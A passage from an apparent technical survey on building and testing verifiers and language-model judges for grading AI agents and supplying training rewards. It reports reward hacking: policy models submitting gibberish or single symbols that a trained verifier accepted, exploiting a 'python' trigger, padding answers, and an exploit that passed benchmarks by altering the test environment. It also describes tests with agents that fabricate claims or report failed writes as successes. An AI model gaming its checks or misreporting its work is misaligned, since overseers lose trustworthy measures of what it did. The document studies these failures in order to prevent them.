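| Program | None: the verifier accepts printed text as a result | 55.0% |
| | Check the returned value | 26.0% |
| | Add hidden tests | 0% |

Checking values made the largest difference for tool calls, but the size of each drop in the rate depends on the test set. Ray generated eight kinds of wrong tool call, and the rate falls in steps of about an eighth, so each drop mostly reflects how many of those kinds the fix catches. A designer should repeat the test with errors that the graded agents actually make.

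Ray also tested existing software. Math-Verify, the library for comparing mathematical expressions, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the right value appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer, so accepting them was an error only if the task requires the marking. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 test answers, while Math-Verify could parse 90. A third tool, jsonschema, rejected all 80 wrong tool calls it received, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. A false-accept rate of zero is therefore meaningful only alongside the share of submissions the verifier could parse and the share of correct ones it accepted.

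### When graded credit helps training

A common algorithm for reinforcement learning, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the rewards. The advantage of attempt *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose an agent writes four outage reports and none is entirely right. Under pass-or-fail scoring all four get 0, so the agent has no difference to learn from. If partial credit gives them 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the best report has an advantage of 1.41 and the worst has −1.41.

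The same formula magnifies small scoring errors. If three reports get 0.40 and a verifier bug gives the fourth 0.41, the fourth has an advantage of 1.73. Training then reinforces that report more strongly than the clearly better one in the previous example.

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, add graded scores to a pass-or-fail verifier in a way that limits such errors. Their method, HERO, first uses rules to divide answers to a math problem into correct and incorrect. A reward model, trained to score the quality of answers, then ranks the answers within each group. If *q* is that score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within the group, the reward is

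$$r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha q & \text{if the rules reject the answer} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta q & \text{if the rules accept it} \end{cases}$$

With α and β at 0.05, rejected answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so the reward model can never lift a rejected answer above an accepted one. HERO also gives more weight to problems where the reward model's scores vary more.

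Tao and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 problems with answers that are easy to check using rules. They then tested it on similar problems and on problems with answers that are hard to check.

| Training reward | Easy-to-check problems | Hard-to-check problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Rules alone | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |

Most of the benefit came from grading the wrong answers. When only the answers rejected by the rules received graded scores, accuracy on hard-to-check problems rose from 62.2 to 68.4. Some of those answers may have been correct, so part of the gain may have come from the reward model correcting the rules' mistakes. That part is probably small, since the training problems were easy to check. HERO's advantage over the rules alone was also much smaller when Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-check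 problems (56.5 versus 54.2 on the hard tests).

HERO's bounds give less protection when every answer in a group is wrong. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which would enlarge even differences of a few hundredths, so the reward model alone would determine which wrong answer is reinforced.

### When partial credit holds training back

Partial credit can also teach a model to settle for half-right answers. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why. In the simplest version of their analysis, training pushes the model towards an answer at a rate of

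$$p \times (r - V)$$

where *p* is the answer's current probability, *r* is its reward and *V* is the model's current average reward. A common answer with a moderate reward can therefore get a stronger push than a rare answer with a high one.

Suppose an agent names the search index but gives a vague cause in 30% of its attempts, gives the exact cause in 1%, and is wrong in the rest. If the vague cause earns half credit, the average reward is 0.16. The push towards an answer is how often the agent gives it, multiplied by its reward minus the average. That is 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102 for the vague answer and 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084 for the exact one, so the vague answer gets about twelve times the push. Under pass-or-fail scoring, the average reward is 0.01, and training pushes the agent slightly away from the vague answer (−0.003) and towards the exact one (0.0099).

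Shang and colleagues compared two rewards for training a small Qwen model to follow two instructions at once. An instruction might be to start the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only for following both. When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one with partial credit, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work.

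Despite this result, partial credit can help. Shang and colleagues found a pair of unequal instructions that the model learned quickly with partial credit and failed to learn without it. For models that almost never succeed completely, they cite earlier work in which starting with partial credit and later switching to all-or-nothing credit did better than using all-or-nothing credit throughout.

The choice between exact and partial credit sometimes makes little difference. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to answer questions using tools, once with a reward for exact answers and once with graded credit for the words an answer shared with the reference. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 48.0 with the exact reward and 48.2 with the graded one. Before choosing a reward, a designer can have the untrained agent attempt each task many times. If the agent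 occasionally succeeds completely but often gives one kind of half-right answer, a pass-or-fail reward may be better.

### How training amplifies a verifier's errors

A benchmark with a faulty check gives an agent undeserved credit only when the agent submits a wrong answer that the check accepts. Training makes such answers more common. Ray simulated this with a simple search that kept and altered whichever answer templates earned the most reward. With the faulty math verifier, the final answers had an average reward of 0.967, but the strict verifier accepted only 15.4% of them. When the strict verifier supplied the reward, average reward and accuracy were both 0.762.

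In 94 of 100 trials with math answers, the search needed at most two attempts to find a wrong answer that earned credit. The search drew its templates from a small fixed pool, so a language model might take longer, but it gets many thousands of attempts in a training run.

A reward based on recall alone encourages agents to pad their answers. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, call this "tool spamming" in agents that answer chemistry questions by calling software tools. One of their remedies rewards F1 over the list of calls, so that extra and repeated calls both lower precision. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes the same problem in written answers, where a rubric measures only how much of the desired content a response covers, so a padded response can score high. Its reward combines that coverage with the share of the response that is both necessary and factually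 correct.

The penalty for surplus answers must also be large enough. *A$^2$Search* (2025) trains a model on questions that can have several valid answers. When the reward was 0.8 plus 0.2 times F1, wrong additions lowered the reward only slightly, and the number of answers rose quickly during training. With a weight of 0.8 on F1, the model settled on nearly one answer per question, even though some questions had more. A weight of 0.4 produced a moderate, stable number of answers.

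*Aegis* (2025) combines several protections in a reward for structured findings. Its model reads the record of a group of AI agents working together and lists which agents made which errors. A correct pair of agent and error earns full credit, and a pair with only one part right earns less. Each agent and each error type can earn this partial credit only once. The reward also penalizes false items, repeated items, and lists more than twice as long as the reference, and it is negative if the output isn't valid JSON. This reward would suit the outage report well if the ground truth were complete enough to treat an unlisted finding as false.

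### Rules and models as training rewards

Replacing a rule-based verifier with a language model can replace false rejects with more dangerous false accepts. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied both kinds of verifier in mathematics in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. Answers that the rule-based verifiers accepted were correct more than 99% of the time, but these verifiers recognized only 86% of correct answers on average. They missed more correct answers as the models being graded became stronger.

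To recover some of these answers, the researchers had a small language model recheck everything the rules rejected. A seven-billion-parameter model trained with this hybrid verifier averaged 57.3% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% using rules alone, but training took 25.7% longer.

They then fine-tuned the small verifier on examples of correct and incorrect answers. Its precision on a fixed test set rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, but it did worse when used in training. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply while accuracy fell, according to GPT-4o, which independently graded a sample of the same answers. The model had learned to submit single symbols or long strings of meaningless text, which the verifier accepted. Its best checkpoint reached 55.6%, barely above the result with rules alone.

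The fixed test set missed the problem because it contained ordinary wrong answers, and the trained model had stopped producing those. A different verifier, which outputs a verdict without writing out its reasoning first, resisted these tricks. The reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang and colleagues recommend rules where they work well, and this kind of verifier where a model is necessary.

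### Why some errors do more damage than others

In their survey of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the error. Random errors mostly slow learning. If a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability *a* and rejects a correct one with probability *b*, correct answers earn 1 − *b* on average and wrong ones earn *a*. The difference is

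$$J = 1 - a - b$$

As long as *J* is positive, correct answers earn more on average than wrong ones, and the model can still learn, though more slowly. The survey's error rates for MATH-500 give a *J* of about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language-model verifier.

Some models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards, but this depends on the model. In one experiment in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A Llama model collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%.

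Errors that a model can trigger are far more harmful. In another experiment, accuracy fell to 0.6% with a verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. A set of weak programming tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points. The tests accepted some wrong programs, but the model apparently found no general way to produce more wrong programs that passed.

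An unchecked requirement can be exploitable even without a trigger word. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) asks a model to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, each 1 or 2, but its verifier checks only the last pair. A random guess has a 1-in-4 chance of passing and a 1-in-4,096 chance of being entirely right. An answer with the right last pair earns the same reward whether or not the other five pairs are correct, so the reward gives the model no incentive to get them right.

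For the outage report, a text search for "expired certificate" is therefore more dangerous in training than a parser that occasionally misreads a time. The agent can put the phrase in every report, but it can't control which times the parser misreads.

The evidence comes mostly from narrow settings. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use Qwen models, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no study that trains an agent against a faulty verifier of long, multi-step work, so nobody has measured how quickly an agent would learn to exploit an incomplete check in a findings task. A developer can watch for such exploitation by regularly grading a sample of the agent's latest work with a separate, stricter method, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. If the training reward rises and the stricter score does not, the agent is probably learning to exploit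 the verifier's mistakes.

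## How reliable is a language model as the verifier?

A developer may use a language model as the stricter check on a training reward. Such a judge can recognize the same fault described in different words, which string comparators do poorly. But it also makes errors, and how many depends heavily on what the designer gives it.

### What the judge receives

A judge's prompt can have up to four parts: the submission, the criteria to apply, a reference answer, and evidence such as files or the run's transcript. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, the judge gets a known vulnerability's description and the agent's audit report, and decides whether the report identifies that vulnerability. It only has to compare descriptions, which is much easier than auditing the code.

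A reference can also make a judge too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers, and two of the researchers graded the same answers by hand. The judge accepted about 3% of the answers the researchers considered wrong but rejected 15% of those they considered correct. Some of these rejected answers agreed with the official answer but were less specific. The designer therefore has to state in the prompt how much credit a vague cause such as "configuration changed" earns, or the judge will decide that itself.

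When no reference exists, developers sometimes ask a model to write the grading criteria as well as apply them. Rosset and colleagues found that when a model wrote the rubric and scored the work in the same call, it tailored the criteria to what the agent had done. Their verifier therefore writes the rubric from the task alone, before it reads the agent's work.

### One criterion per call or all together?

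Judging many criteria together can cause a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises the marks for unrelated qualities. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives this as a reason to use a separate call for each criterion. *RubricEval* (2026), which tests how well judges assess whether responses follow instructions, found separate calls more accurate than one call for the whole checklist. Asking the judge to reason before answering also helped, but both changes cost more.

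Separate calls are very expensive when the judge has to read long files each time. Dücker and colleagues tested their verifier, Gandalf, on 24 investment-banking tasks with about a hundred criteria each. They varied the number of criteria per session and measured F1 on the unmet criteria.

| Criteria per session | F1 | Cost of grading all 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.858 | $9.87 |
| 32 | 0.873 | $15.52 |
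| 16 | 0.880 | $25.72 |
| 8 | 0.874 | $43.10 |
| 4 | 0.870 | $71.85 |

The differences in F1 are small, and using fewer than 16 criteria per session only raised the cost. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* for Sauron, a verifier that groups criteria likely to need the same evidence. Giving each criterion its own session raised the cost by 63% and lowered F1 by 0.01.

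*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the nonprofit research organization RAND, compared five ways to get a numerical grade from a judge. Its conclusion seems to contradict *RubricEval*.

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Single rubric | One call contains the task, the full rubric and the grading scale |
| Metaprompting | A model first rewrites the rubric to make it clearer |
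| List of items | The judge checks each required element in a separate call, and a program adds up the results |
| Criteria decomposition | A model splits the rubric into smaller criteria, and a program sets their weights |
| Prompt optimization | Software adjusts the prompt to reduce errors on generated examples |

The report tested five grading methods on student essays, responses to harmful requests, biology answers and records of agents ordering DNA. Overall, the single rubric came closest to the experts' grades, and criteria decomposition consistently did worse than simpler methods. The report's main figure, an error 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of baseline judges, mostly compares models, because the baselines also used a single rubric but ran on different models. It doesn't measure the single rubric's advantage over the other four methods.

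The RAND result is good evidence against elaborate prompts, but weaker evidence against judging findings separately. Most of its tasks ask for one overall grade, such as 1 to 6 for an essay, and a program that adds up smaller judgments may weight them differently than an expert would. The decomposition method chose its weights using 85 generated examples, so poor weights may explain some of its errors. The list-of-items method, which is closest to grading findings, showed no consistent advantage. Dev and colleagues suggest it may still help small models or tasks with long lists. They tested only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, their smaller versions and Claude 3.5 Haiku, none of which is a reasoning model.

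For the outage report, one call could compare all three pairs of causes and return a separate verdict for each. A report with a hundred findings would need several calls.

### What the judge can see

A language model judge can misgrade an output if it doesn't receive all of it. Shi and colleagues' judge gave a perfect financial memo a score of 0.5 because the software that prepared the memo for the judge had extracted the text and tables but left out the charts. When they added a model that could read images, the score rose to 0.98. The judge then caught an agent that had drawn a loss as a gain, and gave that agent's work 0.35.

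The judge marked the items about the missing charts as correct, even though it wrote that it "cannot verify specific data from rendered text". The score of 0.5 must therefore reflect credit lost on other items, and a wrong chart would presumably have earned the same credit as a right one.

Dücker and colleagues compared four verifiers that differ in what they can inspect. They used the banking tasks and a set of personal-assistant tasks, such as managing schedules and contacting people. The table gives the share of criteria on which each verifier disagreed with the human experts.

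| Verifier | What it can inspect | Errors, banking | Errors, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | The agent's files and tools, in the original environment | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| Archipelago | A comparison of files before and after, with the text of changed documents | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| Autorubric | The transcript, but no files | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, through a fixed sequence of steps | 18.5% | 19.8% |

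Gandalf is an agent that starts after the graded agent has finished. It chooses which files to open and what code to run, but cannot change the original work. On the banking tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, it cost $9.81 per pass, while Archipelago cost $46.73 and had almost the same F1 (0.852 against 0.864). Archipelago did much worse on the assistant tasks, where many criteria depend on whether a tool sent a message or created an event. Autorubric did well there because the transcript recorded the tool calls.

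Sanayei and colleagues tested the same four verifiers and Sauron on 100 other personal-assistant runs with 2,586 criteria. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge model, Sauron had an F1 of 0.96, Gandalf and Archipelago 0.92, and Autorubric 0.65. Autorubric's earlier F1 on assistant tasks was 0.93, when it had the full transcript. In this test it graded only the agent's final response, so the missing evidence probably explains much of the drop. Each team's verifier came first in that team's own tests, so the smaller gaps need independent confirmation.

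Sauron reads both the final state and the transcript, and it requires evidence for every verdict. In one example, a criterion requires the Amazon spending in a saved report to match the account data. An investigating model finds $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the account record, and submits each figure as a claim with the location of its source. A program checks exact values against the source. A separate model, which sees only the claim and the cited passage, checks claims that need interpretation. The verifier accepts the "unmet" verdict only if the verified claims support it.

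A test of whether this catches dishonest or mistaken reports used 637 pairs of runs. One run in each pair contained an inserted fault, such as a fabricated claim or a failed write that the agent reported as a success.

| Verifier | Faulty runs detected | Clean runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric with the transcript | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf with the transcript | 74% | 7% |
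| Gandalf without it | 52% | 43% |
| Autorubric without it | 51% | 68% |

Without the transcript, Gandalf was only slightly better than chance at separating faulty runs from clean ones. Many of the faults were visible only in the transcript, so the test favors verifiers that read it. In a separate test of Sauron's parts, access to the transcript mattered much more than the second model's checks on claims. Removing the transcript lowered F1 by 0.15, while removing the checks lowered it by 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%.

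### What should "unknown" earn?

The judge that couldn't see the charts had to mark each item right or wrong. A third option, "unknown", would have let it report the problem instead of guessing. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specifications, offers some evidence that adding a third label reduces agreement only slightly. When judges had to separate contradicted criteria from unsatisfied ones, average agreement between pairs of judgments fell from 94.1% to 92.3%.

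The designer still has to decide how "unknown" affects the score. Sauron marks a criterion as unmet if its budget runs out before it has resolved it. This stops an agent from earning credit for claims that nobody can confirm, but it can also penalize an agent because the verifier ran out of time. The verifier-writing system of Zhang and colleagues instead marks a requirement as unchecked if none of the available evidence could show whether the agent met it.

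Which of the two rules fits depends on why the evidence is missing. If the outage task requires the agent to cite a log line for every finding, a finding without one should get no credit. If the verifier failed to load the log, the designer should fix the verifier and grade the report again.

### Does the judge repeat its verdicts?

MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, uses one judge to compare each answer with a list of factual claims. Zhang and colleagues tested this judge on 500 tasks, using answers whose correct grades they knew.

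| Test | Correct result | Tasks on which the judge erred |
|---|---|---|
| The reference claims, word for word | Accept every claim | 25 |
| The same input graded twice | The same verdict | 72 |
| A correct paraphrase | Accept | 47 |
| Numbers 4% off, with a stated tolerance of 5% | Accept | 100 |
| Numbers 6% off, with the same tolerance | Reject | 40 |

The 72 changed verdicts occurred at temperature zero, which is meant to remove randomness from a model's output. The errors on numbers are harder to excuse, because a single line of code can apply a 5% tolerance correctly every time. Even the simplest string comparison would have accepted the exact copies.

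Shi and colleagues graded three identical copies of one output and got 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. If these were rewards in GRPO, a training algorithm that compares attempts at the same task, their advantages would be −1.36, 0.34 and 1.02. Training would discourage one copy and reinforce the other two, even though all three are the same.

Small inconsistencies also matter more when a task needs every criterion to pass. The judge in *SkillForgeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents follow written procedures, matched human judgments on 96% of 941 decisions, and two runs of the judge differed on only 3.3% of decisions. But in one setting, the share of tasks on which agents followed every step was 26% according to the first run and 20% according to both the second run and the human graders.

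Repeating the grading or adding judges usually helps only a little. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) had judges grade answers to 24 Taiwanese exam questions. Repeated gradings were identical 73% of the time, and average reliability was 0.923 with two judges and 0.922 with six. In *SLR-Eval*, a majority vote of nine judgments agreed with each of two human reviewers about one percentage point more often than a single judgment did. An inexpensive alternative is to grade a sample twice, measure how often the verdicts change, and repeat the grading only for the unstable criteria.

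### How often are the verdicts right?

Researchers usually report agreement with people using Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side's verdict is yes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

In *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks, a judge and human annotators agreed on 250 of 278 decisions, or 90%. The judge passed 71% of the criteria and the annotators 73%, so chance alone would produce about 60% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or 0.75.

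The judge's failing verdicts were less reliable than its passing ones. Annotators overturned 20% of the failing verdicts (16 of 80) but only 6% of the passing ones (12 of 198). People with limited time to check such a judge should start with its failing verdicts.

People also disagree with one another. Two reviewers in *SLR-Eval* agreed on 89.6% of criteria, and a single judgment by a model agreed with a reviewer 89.9% of the time on average. In Dücker and colleagues' banking tasks, two bankers agreed on 92.1%. When a model agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, rewriting an ambiguous criterion may help more than switching to a better judge. Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 criteria on which Sauron and the human labels differed. In 48 of them, Sauron had applied the criterion more strictly than the annotators, and in all but three, the difference came from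 what the criterion meant, not what the evidence showed.

Strong agents can also be harder for judges to grade than weak ones. In *Autorubric*, two judges from different companies graded three research systems and agreed on 78.5% of the criteria. Kappa was 0.65 for the weakest system and 0.40 for the strongest. Agreement measured on weak agents may therefore overstate how well a judge will grade the next generation of agents.

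### Tests that flatter the judge

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* reports much higher accuracy than these studies. GPT-5 altered reference audit reports in three ways. Some reports had slight changes but still identified the vulnerability, some no longer identified it, and some were wrong but opened with a statement that they matched the ground truth. Each judge graded 120 cases of each kind.

| Judge | Valid findings accepted | Wrong findings accepted | Wrong findings accepted when the report claimed to be correct |
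|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 120 | 3 (2.5%) | 4 (3.3%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 120 | 1 (0.8%) | 1 (0.8%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 120 | 1 (0.8%) | 1 (0.8%) |

All three judges accepted the same wrong finding, probably because GPT-5 had left it too similar to the real vulnerability. The newer judges may therefore have made no real errors in the second column. However, a judge that wrongly accepts 2% of such findings would have about a 9% chance of judging 120 of them correctly.

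These results probably overstate the judges' accuracy on real submissions. The valid reports were lightly edited copies of the reference, while an agent describes a flaw in its own words and may locate it in a different function. A judge can accept every edited copy and still reject many correct findings, as the legal judge did with real answers. The wrong reports contained deliberate, meaningful changes, which may be easier to notice than an agent's vague description or a report of a similar flaw nearby. GPT-5 wrote the tests, and all the judges came from the same company, so they may miss the same errors it does.

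Even a few verifier errors can change how agents rank. Eight of the 26 agent configurations in the study found between 32 and 35 of the 120 vulnerabilities, so two or three false accepts could reorder them.

### A low false-accept rate can still mislead

Rosset and colleagues compared their Universal Verifier for browser agents with two older judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge. In-house experts labeled one set of 140 runs, and outside annotators labeled another set of 106.

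| Verifier and model | False accepts, internal | False rejects, internal | False accepts, outside | False rejects, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

Giving the older judges a stronger model mostly replaced false accepts with false rejects. The Universal Verifier made fewer false accepts with the same model, which suggests that its design helps. It scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and then examines the most relevant ones, so it is less likely to miss a brief error message in the middle of a long run.

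The verifier wrongly accepted 8% of the failed outside runs, and the published accuracy implies that only about 17% of all the outside runs succeeded. Out of 100 such runs, it would accept about 12 of the 17 successes and 7 of the 83 failures, so more than a third of the accepted runs would be failures. That may be tolerable for a benchmark score, where false accepts and false rejects partly cancel, but it would be a serious problem when collecting successful runs as training examples.

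Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. Its kappa was 0.64 on the internal runs and 0.58 on the outside ones, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators. However, the outside annotators also judged each run before and after seeing the verifier's reasoning, and their kappa with the verifier rose from 0.39 to 0.63. The 0.39 is the better measure of independent agreement. Nearly all the changed judgments went from success to failure, either because the annotators noticed real failures they had missed or because they adopted the verifier's stricter standard.

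### What to put in code and what to leave to a judge

Shi and colleagues recommend using code to check criteria that need exactly repeatable results, such as counts and format checks. Gandalf's error rates on the banking tasks suggest how much this would help. Gandalf was wrong on 4.8% of criteria about literal values, 4.9% of those about required sections and files, and 7.0% of those about calculations, compared with 15.4% for tracing figures between files and 16.1% for visual presentation.

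The judge was therefore most accurate on the checks that code can often do instead. If code handled all literal values, required parts and calculations, Gandalf's error rate on the remaining criteria would be about 12.7%, compared with 9.2% overall. The designer has to measure the judge's accuracy again on the criteria it will still decide.

The outage report could divide the work like this:

| Check | Method | Reason |
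|---|---|---|
| Is the component on the supplied list, and has the agent already reported it? | Code | Both questions have exact answers |
| Is the onset within the tolerance? | Code | Judges misapply even a stated tolerance |
| Does the cited log line exist? | Code | A program can search the log |
| Does the log line support the cause? | Judge | The answer depends on what the line means |
| Does the cause match the reference? | Judge | The same fault can have many descriptions |
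| What is the final score? | Code | The formula is fixed |

The judge would receive the two causes, the cited log lines and a written rule for vague answers. It would choose one of "same fault", "true but too vague", "different fault" and "unknown", and quote the words that support its choice. It would not see the agent's statements about its own accuracy, because they contain nothing the judge can check and might sway it.

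Using a language model to write the code has risks too. Zhang and colleagues had their system generate verifiers for 33 command-line tasks without showing it the solutions. The verifiers rejected 97% of the submissions in which the agent did nothing, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. In one of these tasks, verifiers written by two other systems contained a guess at the exact answer and rejected the correct one. A generated check at least gives the same verdict each time, so a person only has to correct it once for all later submissions.

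## How can a verifier be tested before its scores are trusted?

A designer can test a verifier by giving it submissions whose correct scores are already known. A pass-or-fail verifier only needs to pass right work and fail wrong work. A partial-credit verifier needs a stricter test, which checks that it deducts the right amount of credit for an error such as one late onset.

The table lists a suite of tests for the outage report verifier. The verifier pairs findings one-to-one by component and accepts onset times within five minutes of the reference. Each finding earns 1, 0.5 or 0, findings not in the reference count as wrong, and the overall score is F1. Each test submits the four reference findings, changed only as the first column describes.

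| Test submission | Kind | Expected score | Defect it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four reference findings | Reference | 1 | The verifier can't read its own reference format |
| An empty list | No-op | 0 | It divides by zero, or rewards valid JSON |
| Findings in reverse order | Equivalent | 1 | It pairs findings by position |
| All four causes reworded | Equivalent | 1 | It compares causes as strings |
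| Gateway onset of 14:15 | Equivalent | 1 | Its tolerance is too narrow |
| Gateway onset of 14:16 | Near-miss | 7/8, or 0.88 | It checks only that the onset is a valid time |
| Search index cause "configuration changed" | Near-miss | 7/8, or 0.88 | It gives a vague cause full credit |
| Backup job left out | Near-miss | 6/7, or 0.86 | It measures only precision |
| Checkout finding repeated in other words | Near-miss | 8/9, or 0.89 | It counts one fault twice |
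| Gateway cause "not an expired certificate" | Near-miss | 6/8, or 0.75 | It searches for the words |
| Checkout and gateway causes swapped | Near-miss | 4/8, or 0.50 | It compares totals instead of records |
| 36 spurious findings added | Near-miss | 8/44, or 0.18 | It measures only recall |

Writing down the expected scores is useful even before anyone runs the verifier. Here a missing finding lowers the score by 0.143, only slightly more than the 0.125 for a late onset. A designer who thinks missing a fault is much worse than mistiming it can still change the formula. The suite should also compare the credit for each finding, because a late onset and a vague cause give the same total, and a verifier could confuse them without changing the score.

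The designer then deletes one check at a time from the verifier and reruns the suite. Without the onset check, the 14:16 submission scores 1 instead of 0.88, so the suite detects the deletion. Without the one-to-one rule, the repeated checkout finding raises the total credit to 5 and the score to an impossible 10/9. If deleting a check changes no score, either the check does nothing or no test covers it.

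Repeated runs matter most when a judge decides part of the score, but a few repeats can miss an unstable verdict. If a judge gives the wrong verdict on a submission one time in ten, three runs will still agree 73% of the time.

A verifier that runs where the agent can change files also needs to be tested with a submission that attacks it. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three programming benchmarks without solving a task. The official verifiers ran their tests in an environment the agent could modify and relied on the output.

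### Veritas's five conditions

Zhang and colleagues built similar suites for existing benchmarks. They wanted to measure how well *Veritas* writes verifiers by comparing its verdicts with the official ones, so they first had to establish which official verdicts they could trust. They set five conditions:

1. The official verifier accepts the reference solution.
2. It accepts some test submissions and rejects others, so it doesn't give the same verdict every time.
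3. Deleting any one of its checks changes the verdict on at least one submission.
4. A person examines every unexpected verdict and decides whether the verifier or the test submission is at fault.
5. Three runs give the same verdicts.

The researchers call these five conditions gates. They determine whether a task is fit to use and don't affect an agent's score. The researchers applied all five to τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, but only the first, second and fourth to the two command-line benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and TB-Science.

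The first condition removed half of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks. The reference solution failed on 22, produced no verdict on 10, and could not run on one because its environment would not build. Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to their own setup and don't count them as verifier defects. The fifth condition removed two of 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks because their verdicts changed between runs.

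For the command-line benchmarks, the team made wrong submissions automatically by damaging the reference solution's output. Six corruption operators each change one file:

| Operator | Change |
|---|---|
| C1 | Multiply the first number by 1.1 |
| C2 | Remove a field or record |
| C3 | Cut the file to 90% of its size |
| C4 | Alter a comparison or a true value in source code, for example ">=" to ">" |
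| C5 | Empty the file |
| C6 | Multiply a number by 10 (TB-Science only) |

Two further methods stop the reference script after three quarters of its lines or remove its last working line.

Damage of this kind doesn't always make an answer wrong. On Terminal-Bench, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 altered submissions, an apparent false-accept rate of 33%. But 15 of the 44 were functionally the same as the reference, for example because the missing line only printed a message. After reviewing the other 29 by hand, the researchers concluded that 34 of the 44 met every requirement. The fourth condition excludes those 34, which leaves 10 real false accepts from six tasks. If the 89 rejected submissions were all wrong, the false-accept rate was 10 in 99, or about 10%.

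The operators take little effort to use because they need no knowledge of the task, but this also limits them. In the outage report, they could remove the backup job or break the JSON. They would never swap two causes or replace a precise cause with a vague one, so the designer has to write those tests by hand.

### How good are verifiers written by models?

Zhang and colleagues used trusted verdicts to test verifiers that the language model GLM-5.2 wrote. It wrote them in seven ordinary coding scaffolds and in *Veritas*, which adds a description of the evidence the verifier will receive, a library of domain rules, and nine principles for writing checks.

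On the 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, verifiers from the ordinary scaffolds accepted between 30% and 42% of the reference solutions, compared with 45% for *Veritas*. If a missing verdict counts as a rejection, all eight systems rejected more than half of the correct solutions. Missing verdicts were common in some scaffolds, which often failed to deliver a working verifier. But *Veritas* left only 7 of 189 submissions without a verdict, and even if all seven were reference solutions, its verifiers still rejected at least 11 of the 33.

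The generation process helps explain this. It ran each new verifier on the task's untouched starting files and asked for one rewrite if the verifier crashed or accepted them. That catches a verifier that rewards doing nothing, but the process had no correct solution to try, so it couldn't catch a verifier that was too strict.

Models also turn guesses about unstated rules into checks. In one τ²-bench task, an airline customer with silver membership asks to use her full free baggage allowance, which is one bag. The model writing the verifier could not see the airline's policy. It found no bags on any existing booking in that ticket class and required zero bags, so its verifier rejected the correct booking. With the *Veritas* additions to the same scaffold, the model found a rule linking the allowance to membership and required one bag.

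More information helped only when the model also had the principles for writing checks. One principle is to ask whether a correct answer in a different form would pass. On τ²-bench, removing the principles from *Veritas* lowered its agreement with the official verdicts from 0.79 to 0.25, because the model wrote more checks and rejected more correct work. The same scaffold with no additions reached 0.56.

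### Can anyone reach the threshold?

A verifier can accept a reference solution even when no agent could pass it fairly. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem while building the benchmark described in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*. Agents in the benchmark either repair scientific software that no longer runs or rebuild engineering programs, such as circuit simulators, from a written specification.

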